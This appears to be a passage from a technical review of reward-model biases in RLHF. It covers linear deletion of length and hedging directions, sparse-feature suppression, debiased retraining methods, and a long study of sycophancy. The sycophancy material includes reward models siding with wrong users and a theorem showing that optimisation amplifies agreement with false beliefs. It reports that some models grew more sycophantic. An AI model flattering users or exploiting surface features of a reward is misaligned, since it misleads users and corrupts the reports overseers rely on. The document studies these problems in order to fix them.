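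On 807 school mathematics questions, which can be graded without a judge, the correction raised average best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain came entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four reward models changed by more than 0.2 points. Before the correction, their scores had almost no correlation with length among the 64 attempts (at most 0.03 in absolute value). The penalty in the earlier test applied to artificially expanded solutions, and ordinary attempts are probably rarely that long. A rewriting test can therefore reveal a real bias that does not affect selection among the answers a policy actually writes.

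Fein and colleagues also ran an older correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how the reward depends on length over all prompts and subtracts the estimate. On AlpacaEval, it cut the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average size of the correlation was 0.116, slightly higher than without the correction. Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the drop in the pooled correlation was a misleading sign of success.

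### Hedging

The hedging direction came from answers with and without the sentence of doubt used in the earlier test. Removing this direction almost eliminated the penalty on hedged correct answers, which had averaged 22.6 percentage points. Afterwards, the effect of adding the sentence ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

Removing the blanket penalty on hedging also made the preference for direct answers depend more on whether the model got the question right. On PlausibleQA, the Llama-based Skywork model had preferred the direct version of a correct answer 98.8% of the time on questions it got right and 87.2% on those it got wrong. After the deletion, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. The model already had some information about its own reliability, but the penalty was large enough to mask most of it. The correction went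 too far in some cases. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the smallest Skywork model went from preferring the hedged version of a wrong answer 2.9% of the time to 82.9%, which is the desired direction, but it then preferred the direct version of a correct answer only 62.7% of the time, even on questions it got right.

These tests used new questions but the same sentence of doubt. To see whether the correction also affected ordinary hedging, Fein and colleagues looked at 257 cases from RewardBench 2 in which the correction changed the preferred response. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The responses preferred after the correction averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those preferred before. The direction seems to represent more than one fixed sentence, although the difference is modest.

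Deleting directions also shrinks the gaps between scores. When Fein and colleagues deleted the length, position and hedging directions together from the Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 fell from 10.68 to 5.52. In the RLHF objective, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty $\beta$. A policy trained with the corrected model might therefore behave better partly because the optimisation pressure is weaker, so a fair comparison would first rescale the scores.

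### Confidence and the strength of the deletion

Fein and colleagues used a different correction for explicit statements of low, medium or high confidence. They built a direction for each level and deleted all three. Because the directions overlap, they first applied Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction whatever it shares with the earlier ones. The table shows how the strength of the deletion affected the rank correlation between preferred confidence and accuracy, where higher is better.

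| Reward model | No deletion | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B (Qwen3) | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork, 0.6B (Qwen3) | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI, 8B (Llama) | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork, 8B (Llama) | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full deletion doubled the correlation for the two Qwen-based models and cut it by more than 60% for the two Llama-based ones. A statement of high confidence can score well because the model rewards confident wording in any answer, or because it detects that this particular answer is right. Deletion weakens both effects if they lie along the same directions. The Llama-based models were better calibrated before deletion, so it could reduce their calibration more.

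No single correction strength $\alpha$ suits every model, and the uncorrected correlation is only a rough guide to choosing one. Anyone using this correction would need labelled questions to set $\alpha$ and separate ones to measure the result, because taking the best value in each row of the table would make the method look better than it is.

### Why deletion failed for agreement

For agreement with the user, the prompt contained a question and a suggested answer. The direction separated responses that repeated the suggestion from those that gave another answer. Fein and colleagues then measured how often a wrong suggestion led the reward model to err on a question it would otherwise get right, and how often a correct suggestion helped it on a question it would otherwise get wrong.

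Averaged over the five models and four sets of questions, deletion lowered the rate of giving in from 44% to 38% and the rate of benefiting from correct suggestions from 51% to 27%. The AllenAI model did worst on the mathematics questions, where its rate of giving in rose from 76% to 89% and its rate of benefiting from correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%.

A simple example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose the reward model adds 2 points to the answer that agrees with the user and 1 point to the answer its other features favor. When these are different answers, the user's answer wins by 2 to 1, whether or not it is right. Removing the 2 points makes the other answer win, which corrects the result if that answer is right but introduces an error if the user is right. A direction for agreement alone doesn't contain information about whether the user is right.

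Measured help fell by 24 points while giving in fell by only 6, which is a worse result than this trade-off requires. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same directions as useful signals. The direction also came from bare answers such as "The answer is 42", so we can't tell from their result whether deleting the direction for a narrower feature, such as flattery, would work.

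### Low and high complexity

Fein and colleagues use these results to divide biases into two classes. Length, hedging and position (a preference for an answer because of its place in a list) are low-complexity biases, which a linear correction can reduce. Agreement and a preference for the style of particular language models are high-complexity biases, which resist linear correction. They intend the classes to describe which corrections work, and do not claim that the low-complexity biases are strictly linear inside the model.

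Further evidence comes from iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations, removes the direction the classifier found, and trains another classifier on what remains. If a single direction carries the difference, the second classifier should do no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The ranges below cover all five reward models.

| What the classifier separates | AUROC before deletion | AUROC after one deletion |
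|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise solutions | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions of the chosen option | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Styles of language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong claims and with correct ones | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

Length and hedging fit the first class well. The smallest Skywork model is a partial exception, since a second classifier could still distinguish verbose from concise solutions with an AUROC of 0.77. This model probably represents length along more than one direction.

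The evidence for the rest of the division is weaker. Style behaves much like position in this test, with a moderate AUROC that falls nearly to chance after one deletion, yet the two are in different classes. Deletion didn't reliably reduce position bias. On mathematics questions, it cut the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the spread fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 for the smallest Skywork model and didn't shrink for the Llama-based one.

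The agreement row measures how well a classifier separates agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one, whereas the other rows, such as length, measure how well it detects the feature itself. A classifier could probably separate agreement from disagreement quite easily. But the low AUROC suggests that these activations contain no strong linear signal for whether the user's claim is true. A linear correction would need such a signal to penalise only the harmful kind of agreement.

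### Suppressing sparse features

*SteerRM* splits the activation into finer pieces with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. The dictionary has 131,072 features per layer, of which about 34–50 are active for a typical text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 responses with Markdown formatting and a plain version of each. *SteerRM* ranks features by how much more active they are in the formatted version and how consistent this difference is across pairs. It then sets the top ten to zero and rebuilds the activation from the others.

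Across six reward models, removing the direction raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the richer formatting. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on Easy, where formatting had been a helpful shortcut, and by 1.0 on Normal. This pattern is expected when a confound is removed, but much of the bias survived. For one Skywork model, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to 27.

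*SteerRM* also includes a small test of the method on politeness. GPT-4.1 mini added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong responses in 200 mathematics and programming pairs. This reduced the accuracy of the same Skywork model from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing ten politeness features raised it to 66.0%, a gain of ten pairs. *SteerRM* doesn't report the corrected model's accuracy on the original pairs, so some of the gain might have appeared without any added politeness.

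The main requirement is a pretrained autoencoder that fits the reward model. The Llama autoencoders were trained on the base language model and reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. Even in those layers, replacing an activation with its reconstruction typically changed the score by 0.65–1.14 points with no feature suppressed. Features also don't transfer safely between reward models. Suppressing those found in the Skywork model raised another model's Hard accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered its Easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2%.

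*SteerRM* calls sparse decomposition a prerequisite because a simpler correction reduced average accuracy to between 47.6% and 59.5%. That correction subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every response, including plain ones. Projection instead removes only as much of a direction as each response contains. At the last layer, the subtraction would lower every score by the same amount and leave rankings unchanged, but *SteerRM* applied it at earlier layers, where later computation can make the shift affect scores unequally. The drop in accuracy is therefore not evidence against projection, and Fein and colleagues' results show that projection can work without an autoencoder.

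### Retraining instead of deleting

Four other methods train a new reward model that is meant to ignore surface features from the start. They can handle confounds that no single direction captures. But retraining changes many parts of the model at once, so an improvement doesn't show where the confound was.

CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, splits the activation into a causal part, which alone determines the reward, and a non-causal part. A second head is trained to predict human preferences from the non-causal part, while the network is trained to make that prediction fail. The researchers planted a confound by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. On test pairs with the phrase added at random, a standard reward model trained with the confound was 11.4 points less accurate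 than one trained on clean data, while the drop for CausalRM was 1.7 points.

CausalRM doesn't require the confound to be identified in advance, but it depends on the split separating quality from style, which its training objective doesn't guarantee. A confound helps to predict human choices in the training data, so forcing the non-causal part to be useless for prediction would, if anything, push the confound into the causal part. Much of the benefit probably comes from a separate penalty on how much information the causal part retains. InfoRM, an earlier method that uses such a penalty without the split, lost 4.0 points in the same test.

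*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum et al., 2025) proves that quality can be separated from surface features under stated conditions. One option is to label the confound, and the paper's method, CARD, then learns a representation that is independent of the label. The other is to use several annotators who all care about every aspect of quality and have no surface preference in common. If every annotator likes long answers, this second approach treats length as part of quality. In the paper's experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers more often in training than in some of the test sets. CARD's worst accuracy across the test sets was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. Requiring independence also discards any quality that really does vary with the labelled feature.

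*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Crome. A language model lists what makes an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and writes better or worse versions of existing answers on each point. The reward model trains on these pairs and on pairs of answers to an unrelated question, which are labelled as ties to teach it that neither length nor polish matters when both answers are irrelevant. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares answers in pairs, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. The method depends on the language model identifying quality and changing it without changing much else, which is also the difficulty with counterfactual pairs.

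CARP, the most recent of the four, rewards answers from which the prompt can be reconstructed. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to predict an internal representation of the prompt from the response, and added its error to the Bradley-Terry loss. For a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, but accuracy on the benchmark's safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. A good refusal to such questions may have little to do with what the prompt asked for. The theory behind CARP assumes that surface features are independent of the prompt. This is plausible for a cheerful tone or a stock courtesy, but it can't hold for agreement, because whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said.

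## Agreement with the user: measuring the risk of sycophancy

A tester can judge whether an answer is long or polite without seeing the question, but has to know whether the user is right before counting "Yes, that's right" as an error. This may be why deleting a single agreement direction did not work, and why the sign of Skywork's agreement direction depended on the example texts.

Sycophancy is a practical risk: OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic. To estimate the risk, researchers have studied what annotators prefer, how often reward models favour answers that agree with a mistaken user, and under what conditions optimisation makes a policy agree more.

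### What annotators prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence that annotators favour agreement. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these labels predicted the annotators' choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

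Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether a response was preferred, though not always the strongest. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. The regression didn't distinguish between matching a true belief and matching a false one, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may have been justified.

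*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases. A language model labelled each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and rated on a seven-step scale how strongly each response agreed with the claim. It matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more than the other response, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

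| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in Community Alignment it is almost absent. Much of it is a preference for agreeing with valid claims, which is appropriate. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. The three datasets differ in their annotators, instructions and prompts, so it is hard to say why Chatbot Arena stands out.

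Annotators who always choose the accurate response could still teach a reward model to favour agreement. If users are right in 80% of a dataset's conversations, the rule "agreement is better" predicts 80% of these annotators' choices between a response that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not train a reward model to test it.

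### How often reward models side with the user

Before trying to delete the agreement direction, Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model gave its highest score to the answer the user had suggested ("I think the answer is X"). The rates below cover only questions the model answered correctly without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user | Difference |
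|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.633 | 0.602 | −0.031 |
| Skywork, 0.6B (Qwen3) | 0.431 | 0.840 | 0.409 |
| Skywork, 8B (Qwen3) | 0.237 | 0.959 | 0.722 |
| Skywork, 8B (Llama) | 0.308 | 0.893 | 0.585 |
| AllenAI, 8B (Llama) | 0.583 | 0.996 | 0.413 |

An ideal reward model would score 0 in the first column and 1 in the second. Both columns are needed because a model that always agreed with the user would score 1 in each. The AllenAI model almost always chooses the user's answer when it is correct, but it also does so more than half the time when it is wrong. DeBERTa chooses the user's answer about 60% of the time whether or not it is correct. One tentative sentence from the user makes even the best model switch from a correct answer to a wrong one in almost a quarter of cases.

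The answers in this test gave no reasons, but real sycophantic answers usually do. Sharma and colleagues tested whether reasons make a difference. They collected 266 common misconceptions and scored responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored a sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the correction usually scored higher, but for the hardest group of misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

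The 95% figure partly reflects a preference for detail, because the sycophantic responses included arguments and the bare corrections did not. The sycophantic responses were also unusually persuasive, since another reward model had picked each one from 4,096 samples, so the results are close to a worst case. Crowdworkers who compared the sycophantic responses with the explained corrections became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, although they were not the users who held the false beliefs.

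The Claude 2 reward model sometimes prefers sycophantic responses, but optimising against it had mixed effects on sycophancy. In best-of-N sampling, optimisation made the chosen responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to match its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it.

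### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a condition that determines the direction of the change. Let $\eta = 1/\beta$ be the optimisation pressure (their own notation uses $\beta$ for this), and let the base policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ be the reference model in the RLHF objective. The optimal policy is then

$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\big[e^{\eta r}\big]$$

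Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $A$ is then the agreement rate, and under the new policy it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}[A] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\big[A\,e^{\eta r}\big]}{Z}$$

The old rate can be written as $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[A]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[e^{\eta r}]/Z$, because the last two factors cancel. Subtracting it from the new rate leaves a covariance:

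$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{base}}\big(A,\, e^{\eta r}\big)}{Z}$$

Since $Z$ is positive, agreement rises exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward among responses sampled from the base policy. If the user's belief is false, a rise in agreement is a rise in sycophancy. For a set of prompts, the overall change is the average of the right-hand side over those prompts. The derivation uses nothing specific to agreement, so the same formula holds if $A$ stands for hedging or the number of words.

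Because $A$ takes only two values, the result has a simpler form in terms of odds. Let $p$ be the base policy's agreement rate, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\eta r}$ among agreeing and correcting responses. Then

$$\frac{p_\eta}{1-p_\eta} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ is then $e^{0.5\eta}$.

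| Pressure $\eta$ | Ratio $m_1/m_0$ | Odds of agreeing | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 3.17 | 76% |

Every row uses the same reward model, and the policy goes from usually correcting the user to usually agreeing with them only because the pressure is higher.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero if the base policy almost never agrees with false beliefs. But this protection weakens as the pressure rises. A base policy that agrees with false beliefs 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time at pressure 4.

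### Reward tilt

Computing $m_1$ and $m_0$ requires choosing a pressure. When the pressure is low, $e^{\eta r}$ is approximately $1 + \eta r$, and the change in the agreement rate becomes

$$p_\eta - p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward tilt, the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. In the example, the tilt is 0.5 and the approximation gives a rise of 10.5 points at pressure 1, close to the exact 11.4.

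Reward tilt is easy to measure, but its sign can be misleading at higher pressures, where a few very high scores dominate the exponential average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while agreeing answers score 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The tilt is −0.5, so the prompt looks safe. Agreement falls from a base rate of 30% to 29% at pressure 0.1, but rises to 71% at pressure 1, because the policy now heavily favors the rare agreeing answers that score 5. It therefore helps to check the highest scores in each group as well as the averages.

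Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, except that only the ranking of responses matters. If $U$ is the share of base responses that score no higher than a given response, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[A] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{base}}\big(A,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

In the first example, best-of-4 returns a correction only if all four samples are corrections. The chance of this is $0.7^4$, or 24%, so the system agrees 76% of the time. This rate would be the same even if agreeing answers scored only 0.001 higher than corrections.

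### Tracing the tilt to annotators

Shapira and colleagues also worked out which annotator preferences produce a positive tilt. They consider mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response $y_1$ and one correcting response $y_0$. If $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that an annotator prefers the agreeing response, the mixed-pair statistic for Bradley-Terry training is the average log-odds:

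$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model trained on unlimited data gives each pair a score difference, $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$, equal to its log-odds. The average of these differences is the mean score of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones, so $B(x)$ equals the tilt. The tilt of 0.5 in the example would arise if annotators preferred the agreeing response 62% of the time in every mixed pair.

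Counting how often agreement wins is not enough. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining 10% are so bad that they each win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.09 because the one-sided losses count for much more than the narrow wins.

Real annotators' choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, for example when their preferences between several responses are inconsistent. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which the mixed-pair statistic is 0.32 but the tilt is −0.07. They also proved that the tilt can't fall far below the statistic if the reward model fits the annotators' choices well. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the tilt is at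 most 0.22 below the statistic.

They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the mistaken belief. Nobody appears to have tested this by having prompt writers and independent annotators judge the same responses.

### Measuring the tilt of real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured tilt using factual questions from SycophancyEval, a set of prompts published by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others challenges a previous answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A language model wrote 128 responses to each prompt. It wrote 64 of them with a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) to support the user, and the other 64 with a system prompt to put accuracy first and correct the user if necessary.

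Three public reward models with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters then scored the responses. The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The three models gave similar results.

A positive tilt on a third of prompts is a serious problem if the tilts are large, but the share alone doesn't show their size. Some of the positive tilts may also be noise. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of 64 responses each has a standard error of 0.18. A prompt with a true tilt of −0.1 would then appear positive 29% of the time.

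Some of the prompts are also questionable. In one published example, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct. In another template, the user suggests the correct answer. Both sets of responses should then agree with the user, and a gap between them would not measure sycophancy.

The system prompts may have changed the style of the responses as well as their position. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the agreeing responses could be more encouraging, more assertive or less hedged, and they did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that penalises hedging could therefore show a positive tilt without rewarding agreement itself. Matching the two groups of responses on length and hedging would reduce this problem. Agreement produced on instruction may also differ from agreement that occurs naturally, and the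 effect of optimisation depends on the policy's own responses.

The best-of-N test partly answers this last objection. It used a different language model, without instructions to agree or disagree, and divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt measured earlier. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one, so the sign of the tilt predicted the direction of change on new responses from a different model. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original, but this is weaker evidence because that version already existed and may have been trained with a different reward.

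The theorem describes an ideal optimum that real training only approaches. Training updates a single network that handles all prompts, so what a policy learns on prompts with a positive tilt can also affect its responses to other prompts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence from actual training, although their reward came from a language-model judge with a written rubric. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, one rubric emphasised it and another emphasised its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

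They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two kinds of rubric was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. The steady growth fits the idea that more optimisation amplifies a fixed bias in the reward, but the effect is small given that the values were selected to produce it. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some had the opposite effect.

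### A penalty on agreement

If agreeing answers score too high, one remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from them. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that keeps the agreement rate from rising above that of the base policy:

$$\lambda^{*}(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\eta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.5\eta}$, so the penalty is 0.5 at any pressure. It removes the advantage of the agreeing answers and brings the agreement rate back from 41% or 76% to 30%. In the example with rare high scores, the penalty needed is zero at pressure 0.1 but 1.76 at pressure 1. A penalty tuned in a training run with low pressure may therefore be too small for one with higher pressure.

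The policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. This is because the penalty lowers the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, so better-written answers remain more likely than worse ones, both among corrections and among agreeing answers. However, the penalty doesn't make the policy less sycophantic than it was before RLHF, so in the example it still agrees with a false belief 30% of the time.

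Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. Both versions require a way to identify these prompts, because a penalty applied to every prompt would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

The other requirement is a detector that recognises agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse a belief through selective emphasis. A policy trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. For example, a detector that looks for explicit endorsement might miss "Many people have noticed the same thing". The measured agreement rate would then fall while sycophancy continued. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

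### Using a probe as the detector

An earlier experiment had already tried a penalty of this kind. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic responses. The probe's output $S$ is positive for sycophantic responses and negative for others, and they subtracted it from the reward:

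$$\hat{r} = r - \lambda S$$

They chose $\lambda$ so that, among 32 responses to the same prompt, the penalty typically varied 0.75 times as much as the original reward. For example, if the rewards had a standard deviation of 2 and the probe scores had a standard deviation of 3, $\lambda$ would be 0.5. The original reward therefore influenced the ranking more than the penalty did.

In the test, the policy gave feedback on poems to users who expressed no opinion of the poem, said they liked it, or said they disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than when the user expressed no opinion. The positivity gap is the percentage of cases in which it was more positive when users said they liked the poem, minus the percentage when they said they disliked it. The gap is near zero if the policy ignores the user's opinion and 100 points if it always follows it.

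Papadatos and Freedman used UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, to choose among up to 32 responses for each of 300 poems. As the number of responses increased, the gap widened with the original reward and narrowed with the penalised reward.

This success is compatible with Fein and colleagues' failure to remove agreement by deletion, because deletion stops the reward from depending on a direction, while a penalty can make the reward decrease along it. The tasks also differ. Feedback on a poem should not depend on whether the user likes the poem, so a penalty there does little harm. On factual questions, a penalty helps only if the probe responds more to false agreement than to agreement in general.

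As evidence, Papadatos and Freedman give one example in which words about authenticity and integrity received the least sycophantic scores. They did not measure whether the penalty made the feedback less useful. They caution that probes can be brittle, and the method requires access to the reward model's activations.

### Splitting the reward into separate terms

A single score can't show whether a policy changed its answer because of new evidence or because the user insisted. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, tried to separate these causes by training policies without a learned reward model. For each of 800 questions, they prepared one passage of evidence supporting an opinion and another opposing it. The policy first answered using each passage alone. It then answered again after a user with claimed authority, such as an expert, had asserted the opinion.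 A language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, supplied most of the reward:

- Pressure resistance rewards an answer that doesn't contradict the one given without pressure.
- Context fidelity rewards an answer that follows from the one given without pressure.
- Position consistency rewards siding with the evidence when it opposes the user.
- The agreement penalty applies to hedging and to endorsing the user's opinion.
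- Factual correctness, used only for mathematics and physics, again rewards an answer that follows from the one given without pressure.

The last term has the same formula as context fidelity, so in practice it only gives that term more weight. Mohsin and colleagues removed the other terms one at a time from the training of Llama-3.1 and found that they had distinct effects. Without the pressure term, a measure of how far answers drifted under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15. Without the agreement penalty, drift barely changed, but a measure of hedging and agreement rose from 0 to 0.29.

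The training also reduced sycophancy under a kind of pressure it had not included. On SycophancyEval questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, the rate of sycophancy fell by about 16–17 percentage points in each of five language models, but it remained common. For Llama-3.1, it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%.

Some of the reward terms could reinforce the wrong behavior. Most of the reward measures the policy against its own answer without pressure, so if that answer was wrong, the policy is rewarded for keeping it. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user. The reward also penalizes hedging everywhere, even on questions where doubt is warranted, so correcting for one surface feature may introduce a bias in another.

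However, policies trained this way were no better at questioning a false premise in the user's request or at challenging the user's moral view of a situation. Mohsin and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which trained the policies to resist claims of authority but not to question how a user framed a problem.

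## Cases where the reward model and the policy disagree

Nearly all the tests so far start with a feature that a person has named. Researchers can also start by looking for responses that the reward model scores highly but the policy would rarely write, or that the reward model scores poorly but the policy would often write. The responses with the largest gaps between reward score and policy likelihood form a reward-policy disagreement set. Building one requires no labels, so a developer can screen thousands of prompts and have people review only the few that stand out.

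### Scoring a conflict

In *Targeting Misalignment* (2026), Liu, Khajavi and colleagues have the policy write $N$ responses to each prompt. For each response $y_i$, they record the reward $r_i$ and the log-probability $\ell_i = \log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_i \mid x)$ that the untrained policy gives to the whole response. The two numbers have different scales, so the researchers standardise each within the prompt, by subtracting its average ($\mu$) and dividing by its standard deviation ($\sigma$). The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS, where "proxy" means the reward model) is the remaining gap:

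$$\mathrm{PACS}(x,y_i) = \left|\,\frac{r_i-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\ell_i-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\,\right|$$

A response whose reward is one standard deviation above average and whose log-probability is one below has a PACS of 2.

A second measure covers the prompt as a whole. If the two models order $A$ pairs of responses the same way and $D$ pairs in opposite ways, then

$$\text{K-T}(x) = \frac{A - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

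Liu and colleagues call this the Kendall-tau distance, which is confusing because a higher value means more agreement. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Their algorithm keeps a prompt if its K-T value is below one threshold and its average PACS is above another, $\delta$. All the responses to the selected prompts then go to an evaluator. If the budget is limited, the prompts with the highest average PACS go first. The evaluator's feedback is used to retrain the reward model, which is then used to train the policy, and the cycle can repeat.

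PACS can't exceed 2. It averages about 1.1 when the two models' scores are unrelated, and it is 1.75 when they give eight evenly spaced scores in exactly opposite orders. The highest threshold Liu and colleagues used for safety, 1.6, therefore selects mostly prompts on which the two models strongly contradict each other.

Standardising also magnifies trivial differences. Eight rewards between 2.00 and 2.01 become as spread out as eight rewards between −5 and 5, so a prompt whose responses are equally good can produce a large conflict. Revel and colleagues noticed a related problem in ordinary preference data, where reward models sometimes disagreed with annotators because the two responses were so similar. Requiring a minimum spread in the raw rewards would screen out such prompts.

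### Complementary knowledge and shared ignorance

Liu and colleagues classify conflicts into four kinds, based on the direction of the disagreement and whether at least one of the models learned about the topic in training.

| Conflict | One model has learned about the topic (complementary knowledge) | Neither has (shared ignorance) |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, unlikely response | The reward model may be pointing to a better answer, or the policy may be rightly avoiding a bad one. | The high reward is little better than a guess, and training pushes the policy towards it. |
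| Low reward, likely response | The reward model may be correcting a bad habit, or penalising a good one. | The low reward is also a guess, and training may remove a good answer. |

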